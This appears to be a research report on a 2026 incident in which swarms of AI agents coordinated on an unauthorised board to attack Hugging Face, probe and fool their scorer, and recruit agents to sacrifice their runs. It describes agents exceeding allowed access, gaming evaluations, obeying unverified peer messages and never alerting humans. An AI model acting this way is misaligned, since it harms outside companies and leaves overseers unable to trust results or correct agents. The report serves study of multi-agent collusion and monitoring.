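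The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when none answered. Another found that its work had been overwritten despite a HOLD. A third complained that an agent was ignoring requests to pause and blocking a queue that others needed. Although nearly all the agents were copies of one model, they did not share a common plan or cooperate reliably.

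Some conventions spread because agents copied them from one another, and others because agents had the same idea separately. On July 9, when the board had become too crowded to read easily, one agent created a private mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent invented mailboxes again, apparently without having seen the first. This time other agents adopted the idea, and one later mailbox received 124 entries.

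Agents could post under any name, so they could be mistaken for one another. On July 13, one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and posted 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

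### Experiments that could end an agent's own run

To answer some of the group's questions, an agent had to put its own task at risk. For example, the scorer started after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. Another question was whether an agent's target program would restart in an easier form if it crashed. If the program didn't restart, the agent would have no target left and would almost certainly fail. Wijk and colleagues call such tests self-risking experiments.

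An early volunteer, 53927, had little budget left when another agent urged it to try to force a restart of its container. That agent acknowledged the risk and told 53927 to make a backup first. 53927 announced the test and then went silent, and its transcript ends immediately after the test. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

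A similar warning about another experiment went out on the evening of July 9, after all of that experiment's volunteers had stopped posting. Seven agents had stopped running within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators did not have time to confirm that the experiment was the cause. In both cases, agents that had encouraged or watched a dangerous test also tried to stop others from wasting their runs on it.

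Recruitment later became more systematic. PHASEONE[big] assigned long-running agents to find volunteers, preferably ones about to run out of budget. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, calls these volunteers "sacrificial" in a summary of the investigation. An agent near the end of its run had less work left to contribute, so choosing it made sense for the group as well as for the volunteer. But many attempts on July 10 failed to produce a report from the scorer.

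Early on July 11, recruiters found an agent called URI23816B. A dozen or more others seem to have offered it advice, files or fixes. After URI23816B submitted its answer, a script it had left behind sent the board the beginning of the command that started the scorer. No agent could have learned this alone, because the agent that ran the test was no longer there to read the result. The result did not give the agents a working way to mislead the scorer.

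### Why volunteers thought they had little to lose

The agents expected the scorer to search each transcript for the first appearance of the flag. They thought it would fail any agent that had calculated its flag or read it on the board, even if that agent later solved the task properly. They called such agents "poisoned", and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task. Recruiters told poisoned agents that they therefore had no score left to lose.

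An example with invented numbers shows how much this belief matters. Suppose an experiment would end the volunteer's run but raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 other agents, producing three extra passes on average. If the volunteer thinks it has a 90% chance of passing, it expects to give up 0.9 passes on average, so volunteering is worthwhile by its own standards only if it values another agent's pass at more than 30% of its own. If it thinks its chance is 3%, the threshold falls to 1%.

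Even a slight preference for helping others could therefore lead a poisoned agent to volunteer. An agent that believed it could still pass is a better test of how much IM1's agents would give up for each other.

### 49903 withdraws

Agent 49903 seems to have been in this position. On July 9 it proposed that an agent leave a small script behind when it submitted, which would report to the board when the scorer ran. The report would arrive too late to help the agent that had left the script, and a malfunction could interrupt the scoring and make that agent fail.

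Several agents that were running out of budget tried the idea. Some triggered their scripts by accident and apologised for the false alarms, but a few received signals from the actual scorer. One volunteer reasoned that its script would give its peers evidence that the volunteer itself would never see, and called this altruistic.

When 49903 was ready to submit, it had a more ambitious script of its own in place to test a method that might have made the calculated flag unnecessary. But it was already more than 90% confident in the evidence for that flag. It estimated that the new method would help in less than 5% of cases and had an over 10%, perhaps over 20%, chance of spoiling its task. It deleted the script minutes before submitting.

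By these estimates, the withdrawal was sensible for an agent that cared about its own score. The published part of its reasoning doesn't mention what other agents might have learned from the test. 49903 had helped them by suggesting the idea, which required almost nothing of it, but stopped when helping further would have put its own result at risk. The withdrawal shows that agents did not always put the group first, even when they had proposed the experiment themselves.

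### KAM1196A keeps a promise, at least in its reasoning

KAM1196A had promised to bring down its own target program so that an easier version might replace it. At first it reasoned that the coordinator expected a sacrifice and that it should obey the collective. Later it tried to delay the test by two hours. Another agent, ARVO36861B, told KAM1196A that it was already poisoned, that the result could save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment.

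In its reasoning, KAM1196A noted that the step was irreversible and that its "gut" told it to keep its remaining budget. In favour of going ahead, it cited continuity, fairness, the value of the information to many others, and the reduced value of its own run after it had seen the flag. It decided to honour the promise. The investigators had to reconstruct ARVO36861B's message from two fragments, and they could not confirm that KAM1196A carried out the test.

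The case is good evidence that an agent could be persuaded to accept a sacrifice, but it doesn't show which reason persuaded it. Obedience, a promise, concern for others and a low estimate of its own chances all favored accepting. The same request might have failed if KAM1196A had not been poisoned, as 49903's withdrawal suggests.

### EARLY[big] has more to give up

Recruiters usually looked for agents near the end of their budgets, but EARLY[big] still had a very large budget left. After URI23816B's success, other agents had more information about how the scorer started and could design a more precise test. They asked EARLY[big] to end its run early and try the test. EARLY[big] was poisoned, but it worried that submitting then would lose its remaining chance.

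The others urged it to go ahead. EARLY[big] eventually agreed, reasoning that the sacrifice was rational because its own prospects might already be close to zero. The investigators found this case late in their work and could not determine how the experiment ended.

Extra budget has little value to an agent that thinks it can't pass however long it works, so EARLY[big]'s decision may not have been much more generous than the same decision by an agent with minutes left. Its large unused budget could still have been valuable to the group, since EARLY[big] might have kept working on the shared projects for much longer. A coordinator that only wanted to maximise the group's progress would have had to weigh that lost work against one more report from the scorer.

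The three cases are consistent with agents that care somewhat about their peers but more about their own scores. The cases can't establish this, because the investigators chose them from more than a thousand transcripts and gave no overall count of how many agents volunteered or refused. OpenAI could find every such request in its records and compare acceptance rates between agents that believed they were poisoned and agents that didn't. If agents that thought they had a good chance of passing volunteered almost as often, the belief would explain much less of the behaviour.

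### Why agents said they joined the attack

The best available count of motives covers the attack on Hugging Face, not the self-risking experiments. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment on July 11. Each agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
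| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to its task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting a target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective, or reciprocity | 21 |

Around 60 of the 100 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer or obtain its code, and around 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, according to a separate classification of their motives. Most of these agents could therefore have joined for their own benefit, although a discovery would also have helped others. JAN183411, which later coordinated much of the attack, hoped to find earlier attempts at its own task, but also said that it had a large budget and could help the wider group.

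The figure of 21 does not measure the share of agents that were willing to help, because joining the attack usually didn't require an agent to give anything up, so agents had little reason to justify the decision as help. The category also combines a wish to help peers with an expectation of getting something back. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

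### Refusals, vetoes and silence towards people

A few agents refused to take part. One inspected a suspicious Hugging Face account, concluded that another agent was probably using it for malicious activity, and stayed away. OpenAI quotes two others that rejected the hacking as unethical or clearly wrong. Some agents took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. More often, an agent objected to one action and continued with the rest. For example, one agent with stolen access decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept investigating them.

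In the clearest case of a successful veto, an agent had found login details for an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It described its ethical concerns on the board and asked the others to consent or veto. Agent 38148c vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security, and the first agent obeyed. Yet 38148c had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's files.

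Agents accepted limits from each other, but they also accepted permission that no other agent had the authority to give. One agent had paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Somebody then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered reporting the hacking or other misconduct to a person, and none did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to contact anyone, although they did not look for one. A few instead raised the alarm on the message board, which other agents could read but the people running the evaluation were not watching. Such silence isn't inevitable when agents cheat together. Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment produced many whistleblowers, although its agents had different instructions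 and official channels.

### How much six days of access could establish

The investigators were two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had only a selection of transcripts, which contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

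To check how complete the new set of transcripts was, the investigators tried to find the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages. They found the exact action that posted 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more. They therefore believe that the transcripts include the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but because some transcripts have gaps, they could see only a little over 90% of the activity. The missing agents are unlikely to change the overall picture, but when the end of a transcript is missing, it may be impossible to tell whether an agent ran the experiment it had volunteered for.

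Interpreting the transcripts is a bigger problem than missing data. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. Sol had also taken part in the incident, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators warn that its summaries may be too charitable or make the coordination seem more impressive than it was. One analysis agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice Sol deliberately misleading them but could not rule it out.

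The messages on the board and the quoted reasoning are direct evidence that agents asked for sacrifices and considered making them. The motive counts and the apparent absence of free-riding depend more heavily on Sol's judgement. OpenAI also limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations of agents' reasoning, so much of the published evidence is paraphrase. The investigators say they have noted anything else important to their conclusions that OpenAI withheld.

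They could not study how the helping arose in training, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question and OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained IM1. They also could not run new tests on the model. OpenAI (2026) reported in a July 28 update that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. With access, they could have given new agents the same requests but told half of them that the scorer would accept the flag they already had. If the agents in that half still volunteered, the belief that they had nothing to lose could not be the main reason.

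## Competing explanations of the helping

OpenAI has locked IM1 away, so explanations of its agents' behaviour have to rely on existing records. These contain two kinds of helping. Many agents shared discoveries, which took little effort, and a smaller number risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help others. An explanation that accounts for the sharing may not account for the experiments.

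### The agents faced the same obstacle

The simplest explanation is that the agents worked together because they all needed the same thing. Most had impossible tasks, and a trick that fooled the scorer for one agent would have worked for the rest. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* comes closest to this view. It attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals.

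If this is right, agents should have worked on projects that could help themselves and lost interest once they had passed or could no longer use the results. Most of the activity fits this explanation. For example, nearly all the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face wanted information about the scorer. Impossible tasks also seem to drive cheating when there are no peers to help. Cotra, one of the three investigators, described one such case to Dwarkesh Patel in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, in which an agent whose biology task depended on a missing or broken tool also broke out of its container and cheated.

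Some of the help went to agents with a problem that the helper didn't have. Within four hours of the board's first message, an agent called V8SAME, whose task was possible, retrieved its flag properly and told the others that it matched the one they had calculated. Cotra said that other agents on the board also had solvable tasks, but the investigators don't know how many. V8SAME only had to send a message, and the comparison may also have reassured it about its own answer.

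The scripts that reported on the scorer are harder to explain because they sent their reports after the agent that left them was gone. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that considered whether it could use the information itself. It concluded that its run would probably be over by then, called the result useful to the "shared pool", and added the script anyway.

People on Twitter argued that such volunteers gave up nothing because they thought they had already failed. Dwarkesh replied in an essay that KAM1196A's reluctance shows it thought helping would mean a real loss, and that agents with no hope of passing could have alerted a person instead. The second reply is stronger, because having nothing to lose only removes an agent's reason to refuse a request for help. It doesn't explain why the agent would accept, unless it already has some tendency to help.

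### Sharing paid the sharer back

That tendency might have come from individual reward. According to the same essay, training strengthened the use of Artifactory as a message board because talking to other agents and reaching the internet raised an agent's own score. One commenter on an online forum suggested that the agents were trading favours, each helping because it might need help later.

If agents help because they expect help in return, they should help most when they have time left to receive it, and should prefer partners that can return it. Explicit trades were rare in July, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, since people answer strangers' questions on websites they use themselves without first agreeing on what they'll get back. Help at the end of a run is stronger evidence against it, because the helper won't be there to receive anything in return. Several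 agents passed on their notes at the end of their runs, and the volunteers' runs ended with the experiment.

The lack of free-riding also counts against this explanation. Individual reward favours reading the board over posting on it, so it should produce many agents that take information and give little. But in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) reports that agents were often eager to take on open jobs in the larger projects.

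Several people on the forum objected that individual reward should remove helping, since the most efficient way to finish one's own task includes no work for anyone else. This holds only for tasks that an agent has some chance of passing. Suppose 16 copies attempt an impossible task and all score 0. The average is 0, so every copy's advantage is 0, and training changes nothing, however much time the copies spent helping one another. A habit of helping that the model learned elsewhere could therefore survive among agents with no chance of passing. Many agents in July believed they were in that position.

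Training may also never have included a situation like the self-risking experiments. An algorithm can only discourage behaviour that occurs during training, so IM1 could have been trained entirely on individual reward and still have volunteered when it first faced such a situation. Individual reward can explain why the agents shared when they gave up little by doing so, and why training had not removed the riskier helping, but it doesn't explain why they were willing to take the risk.

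### Agents treated peers' messages as instructions

Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have volunteered because they took other agents' requests on the board as instructions. One researcher they spoke to suggested that training in collaboration could be the reason. They could not investigate this further. OpenAI's report lists messages from other agents among the causes of the incident, and the company now plans to make agents harder to manipulate through unverified channels.

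A forum commenter explained how such obedience could arise. If OpenAI rewarded subagents during training based on the lead agent's result, as WideSeek-R1 and M-GRPO do, a subagent could earn its reward by following whatever instructions the messages contained, without understanding how its work fitted into the whole. Working that out might only waste tokens. This argument doesn't apply if OpenAI trained only the lead agent, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5.

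The commenter compared these agents to ants, which respond to chemical trails left by other ants and don't need to calculate what would benefit the queen. Slave-making ants and parasitic beetles exploit this by giving the signals that get workers to serve them. An agent trained to follow messages could likewise end up working for any agent that wrote like a coordinator.

If agents helped because they were following instructions, they should have responded more to the sender's authority and persistence than to the size of the benefit. Several cases look like this. KAM1196A first reasoned that it should obey the collective, and another agent treated an anonymous GO as authorisation. A third agent received a message allowing it to crash its own target program if it accepted "permadeath", a video-game term for a death the player can't undo. The agent believed it was poisoned and decided to go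 ahead, noting that the team had asked for the test. But the message left the decision to the agent, so it was closer to a request than an order.

The first scripts that reported on the scorer are evidence against pure obedience. On July 9, agent 49903 suggested the idea and several agents tried it before PHASEONE[big] had assigned anybody to recruit volunteers. These agents had still read the suggestion on the board, so their scripts show only that agents didn't need an order. Agents also ignored orders. One agent that obeyed a HOLD noted that many others were violating it. Only a quarter of the attackers whose motives the investigators counted cited an assignment or division of labour.

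Researchers could test whether agents help out of obedience or concern for the group by sending them the same risky request, sometimes from a coordinator and sometimes from a newcomer, and varying how many agents it would help. If acceptance depended mainly on who asked, the agents would be following instructions, whereas if it depended mainly on how many agents would benefit, they would be weighing the group's interest. Outsiders can't test IM1, but they could run the experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the incident and is available to the public.

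### Models imitate human teamwork

Cotra told Dwarkesh that learning from human writing gave the agents concepts such as sacrifice and the collective, while reinforcement learning made them pursue goals. An agent in a large group with a common enemy and little time has learned from many stories about how people act in that situation.

This would explain why agents appealed to promises and fairness, and why Cotra found how they pressured each other very human. It would also explain why models from different companies behave similarly without the same special training. In AISI's tests, for instance, an agent offered to collaborate with others and left them instructions.

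The agents could have been copying only the language of teamwork. Until their third visit to OpenAI, the investigators did not know whether the holds and vetoes had any effect. When they traced whole projects from one agent to the next, they found that agents built on each other's work and mostly obeyed holds and vetoes. This rules out the possibility that the agents were only pretending to be a team, but they could still have been imitating teamwork, because imitation can produce working cooperation as well as talk about it.

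An essay on the forum rejected the idea that the agents were simply altruistic, because their concern did not extend to the people running OpenAI. But human loyalty is often just as narrow, and war stories and crime novels have many characters who would die for their comrades and would never inform on them. They also have many deserters and informers. Since human writing contains examples of almost anything the agents might have done, imitation of that writing explains the form of the helping much better than how often it occurred.

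It also can't explain why models that learned from similar text behave so differently. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, copies of OpenAI's o3 withheld information from one another even though they would have lost nothing by sharing it. Later training must account for much of the difference between those copies and the July agents.

### Copies expect one another to choose alike

The researcher David Krueger has suggested that the agents cooperated because each expected its copies to choose as it did. One forum writer called this the closest thing to a consensus explanation among people who work on AI safety. Cotra made a related point to Dwarkesh, saying that if 1,200 copies of a person faced the same desperate situation, what one did would be strong evidence of what the others would do.

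The argument works best when both players choose at the same time and each benefits from the other's cooperation. But in July, a volunteer's run was about to end, so the volunteer would gain nothing if its copies later volunteered too.

A volunteer could instead follow a rule that it would have chosen before it knew its role. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten agents out of 100 volunteer. Each gives up a 3% chance of passing to run an experiment that raises every non-volunteer's chance by one percentage point. An agent that didn't know its role could expect to gain 9 percentage points and lose 0.3, so it should favour the rule. Once it knows it is a volunteer, it can expect only a loss, but it still has to follow the rule.

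None of the published reasoning contains this argument. KAM1196A came closest when it cited its promise, continuity and fairness, but it did not mention copies. The argument was common in the one-shot games that Kundu and colleagues ran. OpenAI allowed few direct quotations from July, though, so the argument's absence from the published reasoning is suggestive rather than conclusive.

Being copies also helped the agents coordinate. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense without more context, and suggest that this is because similar models were working on similar tasks. But easier coordination doesn't explain why an agent would take a risk for the others.

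Agents running on IM1 and on GPT-5.6 Sol used the same board, so OpenAI could check whether agents favoured their copies. If IM1 agents helped one another more than they helped Sol agents doing similar work, shared identity might be part of the reason. Equal treatment would be harder to interpret, because the names on the board came mostly from tasks and agents may have assumed that everyone there was a copy.

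The forum essay that rejected simple altruism proposed a variation in which the agents have no firm boundary between themselves and others. Its writer compares their intelligence to a liquid that can flow into any purpose. Training changes the model, not the individual agent, so the model learns to produce text that fits a successful run. When the model reads a friendly message from another agent, it may continue that agent's work as if it were its own.

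However, reinforcement learning does treat the text an agent writes differently from the text it reads, because the reward makes the agent more or less likely to write only what it wrote itself. The agents also told themselves apart from one another. PHASEONE[big] chose its name to distinguish itself from PHASEONE10841, which had the same task. Another agent considered whether a peer's success would improve its own score, and decided that helping would be altruistic.

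### Training rewarded the group's score

Team reward is the only one of these explanations in which training directly favours sacrifice. A forum post argues in detail that OpenAI trained agents in groups, where each agent submitted an answer and received the sum of the group's scores. On difficult tasks, this would teach agents to look for one another, try different approaches and accept failure when the others could learn from it. Training with subagents would not be enough, because they have no score of their own to give up. Dwarkesh also suggested to Cotra that a shared reward could explain the altruism.

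In July the agents no longer shared a score, so the habit of helping must have carried over from training. That part of the explanation is plausible. Cotra pointed out that developers would discard a model that tried hard only when it expected a training reward, because it would be useless to customers. Developers therefore keep models whose habits persist outside training.

OpenAI has used team rewards in OpenAI Five, in the language experiments of Mordatch and Abbeel, and in a game of hide-and-seek. In hide-and-seek, the hiders received +1 if they were all hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. These systems were not language models, so they show that OpenAI knew the method but reveal little about how it trained IM1.

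Agents that had learned to raise a group's total would be expected to risk the least valuable attempts and protect the most valuable ones. The recruiters did this when they looked for volunteers that were poisoned or nearly out of budget. An agent called GSTX[big] also did this when DUPB, which was not poisoned, asked whether it could use a new technique to fake a proper solution. GSTX[big] advised it not to try yet, because a mistake could ruin an attempt that was still valuable. A sensible human colleague would have given the same advice, so it is consistent with the team-reward explanation but doesn't prove it.

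49903's withdrawal doesn't fit so well. Six hours after the board's first message, 76 agents had posted there. 49903 estimated at most a 5% chance that its new method would matter. At 5%, if the method would then have let all 76 pass, it was worth 3.8 passes on average, while a 20% risk to 49903's own task meant an average loss of 0.2 passes. An agent that valued every pass equally should have run the test if the test had more than about a one-in-19 chance of giving the others a usable answer. These figures are rough, but 49903 didn't attempt the comparison in its published reasoning.

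Cotra thinks the agents accepted a loss when the benefit to the group was large and refused when it was small. This pattern would fit a team reward that gave extra weight to the agent's own score, as OpenAI Five's did early in training. It would equally fit a model that had learned from people, who tend to behave this way without any shared score.

The main objection on the forum was that ordinary language model training scores each answer separately. OpenAI has not said that agents with their own answers ever shared a score. The subagent training it has described is closer to what the obedience explanation requires. But that explanation also depends on a kind of shared score, since the subagents must learn from the lead agent's result. The two explanations therefore differ less over the reward than over whether the agents learned to value the group's success or to do as they were told.

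Agents in Anthropic's experiments coordinated less well, which some people on the forum took as a sign that Anthropic had not used team reward and OpenAI had. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic has not disclosed how it trained those models, and its agents did worst when many of them had to edit the same code, which tests skill at joint work more than willingness to help. Agents running on Mythos 5 settled most of their conflicts peacefully, and the July agents sometimes overwrote each other's work too.

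### Does kin selection explain any of this?

The forum post arrived at team reward through an analogy with kin selection, because the July volunteers seemed to help their copies as some animals help relatives. The analogy points to the right question, which is how the recipient's gain feeds back to whatever made the helper help, but in most of these explanations the answer has nothing to do with kinship.

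Kin selection requires that individuals inherit different tendencies to help, that help goes to carriers of the helping tendency more often than chance would allow, and that this help increases the carriers' share of the next generation. The IM1 agents in July had no inherited differences, and the evaluation didn't change the weights. Kin selection therefore can't have operated during the incident, and could only have played a role earlier, in how OpenAI made the model.

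With a team reward, the algorithm compares attempts that differ by chance and strengthens helping because the reward includes the recipient's score, whether or not the recipient is a copy. Two unrelated models from different companies would also learn to help each other if a developer gave them a shared score. In OpenAI Five, the fraction that corresponds to relatedness is a setting the developers chose, and it would be the same if the five heroes had separate networks. Calling the copies "kin" in such cases adds nothing to saying that they were trained on a shared score. It can even mislead, because it suggests that copies will help one another whatever the reward, but Kimi learned to defect against its own copies when training scored each attempt separately.

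The other explanations meet even fewer of the conditions. Help between agents that share an obstacle is a by-product benefit, and help given in expectation of a return is reciprocity. Ants evolved a similar obedience to messages through kin selection, but a subagent would learn it from the lead agent's score. Kin selection among our ancestors may partly explain human loyalty, but a model acquires loyalty by predicting text. Reasoning about copies requires only that two agents decide alike, for whatever reason.

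The comparison would truly apply to one process, selection between families of agents. A forum commenter argued that a family of agents inclined to help one another would outperform a selfish family, even if nobody rewarded the sacrifices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer runs 100 copies of each of two versions of a model and scores every copy separately. The copies of version A ignore one another, and 30 pass. Five copies of version B ruin their own attempts by running experiments that help the rest, and 40 of the other 95 pass. If the developer keeps version B, the tendency to sacrifice survives, although no copy ever received a reward for it.

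This example meets all three conditions because the versions differ, the help goes to copies of the same version, and their success decides which version the developer builds on. Another commenter replied that companies don't usually make versions of a model compete in this way. Developers do compare versions before choosing one, but only a handful, whereas reinforcement learning compares millions of attempts. Selection between versions is therefore probably a much weaker influence than the reward, unless a developer repeatedly chose the version whose copies did best as a group. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this with IM1.

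| Explanation | What it predicts | Fit with the July records |
|---|---|---|
| Shared obstacle | Agents work on what could help themselves and stop when it can't | Good for most of the activity; poor for V8SAME's message and for reports that only others could use |
| Individual reward | Agents share cheaply while they can still benefit, and many read more than they post | Good for cheap sharing; poor for help at the end of a run and the apparent lack of free-riding |
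| Peers' messages as instructions | Agents respond to authority and pressure more than to the size of the benefit | Good for KAM1196A and agents that joined projects without much thought; poor for 49903 and the earliest volunteers |
| Imitation of people | Agents appeal to promises, fairness and loyalty, and help within limits | Good for the language and the reluctance; too flexible to predict how often agents help |
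| Reasoning about copies | Agents argue that their copies will choose as they do, and favour copies | Poor; the argument is absent from the published reasoning, and nobody has tested for favouritism |
| Team reward | Agents seek each other out, keep helping after they finish, and accept losses that raise the group's total | Good for the self-risking experiments and the choice of volunteers; poor for 49903; OpenAI has not confirmed the reward |

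## How to tell harmless coordination from dangerous coordination

An overseer has to decide which cooperation to allow even while its cause is unknown. Some of the July agents' cooperation resembled ordinary teamwork, and some of it supported an attack on another company. Banning all contact between agents would prevent both kinds. Telling the two kinds apart requires a definition of unwanted cooperation, and the published definitions disagree.

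### Definitions by intent and by effect

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divide failures among AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people don't want them to. Collusion usually means secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense, but Hammond and colleagues use the word more broadly. They point out that it is hard to attribute intent to a simple trading program, and that agents with a common goal can also collude if their developers would reject that goal.

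*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines collusion more narrowly, as agents secretly working together to get around the rules or objectives of a system's designer and benefit at others' expense. Such agents aim to subvert the system, although the framework adds that they may do so without explicit malicious intent.

Other definitions drop intent altogether. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, discuss one that Foxabbott and colleagues proposed in 2023. Let $U^i(\pi)$ be how well agent $i$ does when the agents follow the joint policy $\pi$. A different joint policy, $\pi'$, is weakly collusive if

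$$U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi)\ \text{for every colluder } j, \qquad U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi)\ \text{for every victim } i$$

It is strongly collusive if, in addition, no agent could do better under either policy by changing only its own behaviour.

Rose and colleagues object that the attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit this definition, because it left no agent worse off and none clearly better off, and the company it harmed was outside the evaluation. They prefer to ask whether agents took actions that an outside party, such as the platform's operator, considers harmful. They also require the agents to have communicated, explicitly or implicitly. If the agents didn't communicate, they call the behaviour coordination or cooperation.

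The communication requirement fits copies poorly. Hammond and colleagues note that a common cause can link two agents' decisions, as messages can, and copies have such a cause in their shared weights. Two copies that check each other's code might both approve the same flaw without communicating, and the overseer would be no better off than if they had agreed to approve it.

Whether behavior counts as collusion can depend on whether the definition is based on intent or effect. Suppose an agent saves its test answers in a shared folder for its own later use, and a copy taking the same test finds and submits them. A definition that requires a secret agreement or a plan against the evaluator would not count this as collusion, because the agents had neither. A definition based on effect would, because the evaluator gets a false result. The July agents' attempts to fool the scorer are the reverse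 case, since the agents intended a deception that could not affect their scores.

Effects are easier to establish from records than intent, and they matter to anyone they harm. But intent is a better guide to what agents will do next, since agents that tried and failed to fool one scorer may try again with another. The definition of collusion used here depends mainly on effects, so some evidence of intent is needed too.

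OpenAI doesn't regard communication between agents as a problem in itself. It asks whether it authorised the channel, which avoids the question of motive. It accepts subagents that use its official tool, and objects when agents on separate tasks improvise their own. This rule is easy to apply, but whether cooperation is authorised doesn't determine whether it is dangerous.

Judging cooperation from messages alone is also difficult. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing collusion, uses an AI judge to grade agents' discussions from 0 to 5. Grade 2 covers mild coordination that "could be normal cooperation", and grade 4 covers an explicit coalition or secrecy. The scale measures how clearly agents colluded, not how much damage they did, so a secret agreement about something trivial could get a higher grade than an open discussion that helped an attack.

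### Six questions and six cases

Six questions together cover more of what an overseer needs to know than any single definition does. The first four adapt ideas from published work, and the last two are this report's own synthesis.

- Was the channel permitted? This is OpenAI's distinction. The company is drawing up rules under which unauthorised coordination between agents or runs would trigger a response from its staff.
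- Whose goal does the help serve? OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another among the four patterns behind the July incident.
- Who bears the cost? Foxabbott's and Rose's definitions both depend on harm to somebody, which could be another agent, an outside company or an evaluator.
- Can the overseer see and understand it? *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends tracking agents' messages, their use of tools and what they write to memory.
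- Does it stop when told to? Anderson raises a related concern about corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown.
- Would the agent tell a human about it? Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that considered alerting a person, but did not propose this as a way to classify cooperation.

The table applies these questions to cases from 2026. "Untested" means that no overseer is known to have told the agents to stop.

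| Case | Channel permitted? | Whose goal? | Who bears the cost? | Can the overseer see it? | Stops when told? | Tells a human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagents using the official tool | Yes | The user's | The user, in computing time | Yes | Untested | Usually, in the lead agent's report |
| The May 12 request for a file | No | The asking agent's | Nobody known | Readable, but staff missed it at first | Untested | No sign of it |
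| Sharing test answers | No | The agents', to score higher | The developer, which gets a false result | Readable once found | Doubtful; agents backed up wiki pages that a moderator was deleting | No sign of it |
| Recruitment for self-risking experiments | No | The group's, to fool the scorer | The volunteer and OpenAI | Only afterwards | Untested with people | No |
| The veto on emailing a dataset owner | No | The owner's, in effect | The agent that drops its plan | Only afterwards | Yes, when a peer objects | No, only the message board |
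| Silence towards humans | None needed | The group's, in effect | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Only in the agents' reasoning | Untested | No |

The recruitment and the veto both happened on the forbidden board, but the recruitment was meant to help with cheating and the veto protected an outsider. An overseer that punished every message there would discourage both. The use of an unauthorised channel is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a poor measure of harm. Harmful coordination can also happen through permitted channels, as in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, where a method of cheating spread first through the official library.

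The immediate harm can also be a misleading measure of danger. The May 12 request apparently harmed nobody, but it was the first post on the board through which agents later shared ways to reach the internet. An overseer could reasonably treat such a post as harmless and still close the board.

The July records contain little evidence about whether agents would have stopped when told to. Agents rebuilt the board after OpenAI erased it, but there is no sign that anyone had told them the board was forbidden, so rebuilding it was not the same as disobeying an order.

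Silence is the hardest case to classify, because an agent that reports nothing may not be trying to protect anyone. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, so the silence looks more like indifference than an agreement to hide something. Its effect was still serious. Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until a security alert went off on July 19. If one agent had reported the activity on July 11, OpenAI could have known eight days earlier. But the agents had no obvious way to report it, so a fair test of whether agents would tell a human must first give them a way to do so.

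Adding up the answers would not give a useful danger score. Serious harm to an outsider is reason enough to intervene, even if every message was public and authorised. A harmless request for a missing file may also produce several worrying answers.

### How harmless steps add up

Some harm can't be seen by checking any one agent's work. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to split an espionage campaign into innocent-looking tasks, then given them to separate Claude agents. People planned that division of work, but agents that divide up work themselves could produce a similar result if each sees only its own part.

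A monitor can miss such a pattern when it judges each agent separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 groups of agents is carrying out an attack, and that each step a monitor sees is three times as likely in an attack as in ordinary work. A single step raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to only about 0.3%. If eight agents each take one such step, and the steps are otherwise unrelated, the odds become

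$$\frac{1}{999}\times 3^8 \approx 6.6$$

which is a probability of about 87%. The monitor needs no new information about any agent to reach this conclusion, only a way to consider all eight together.

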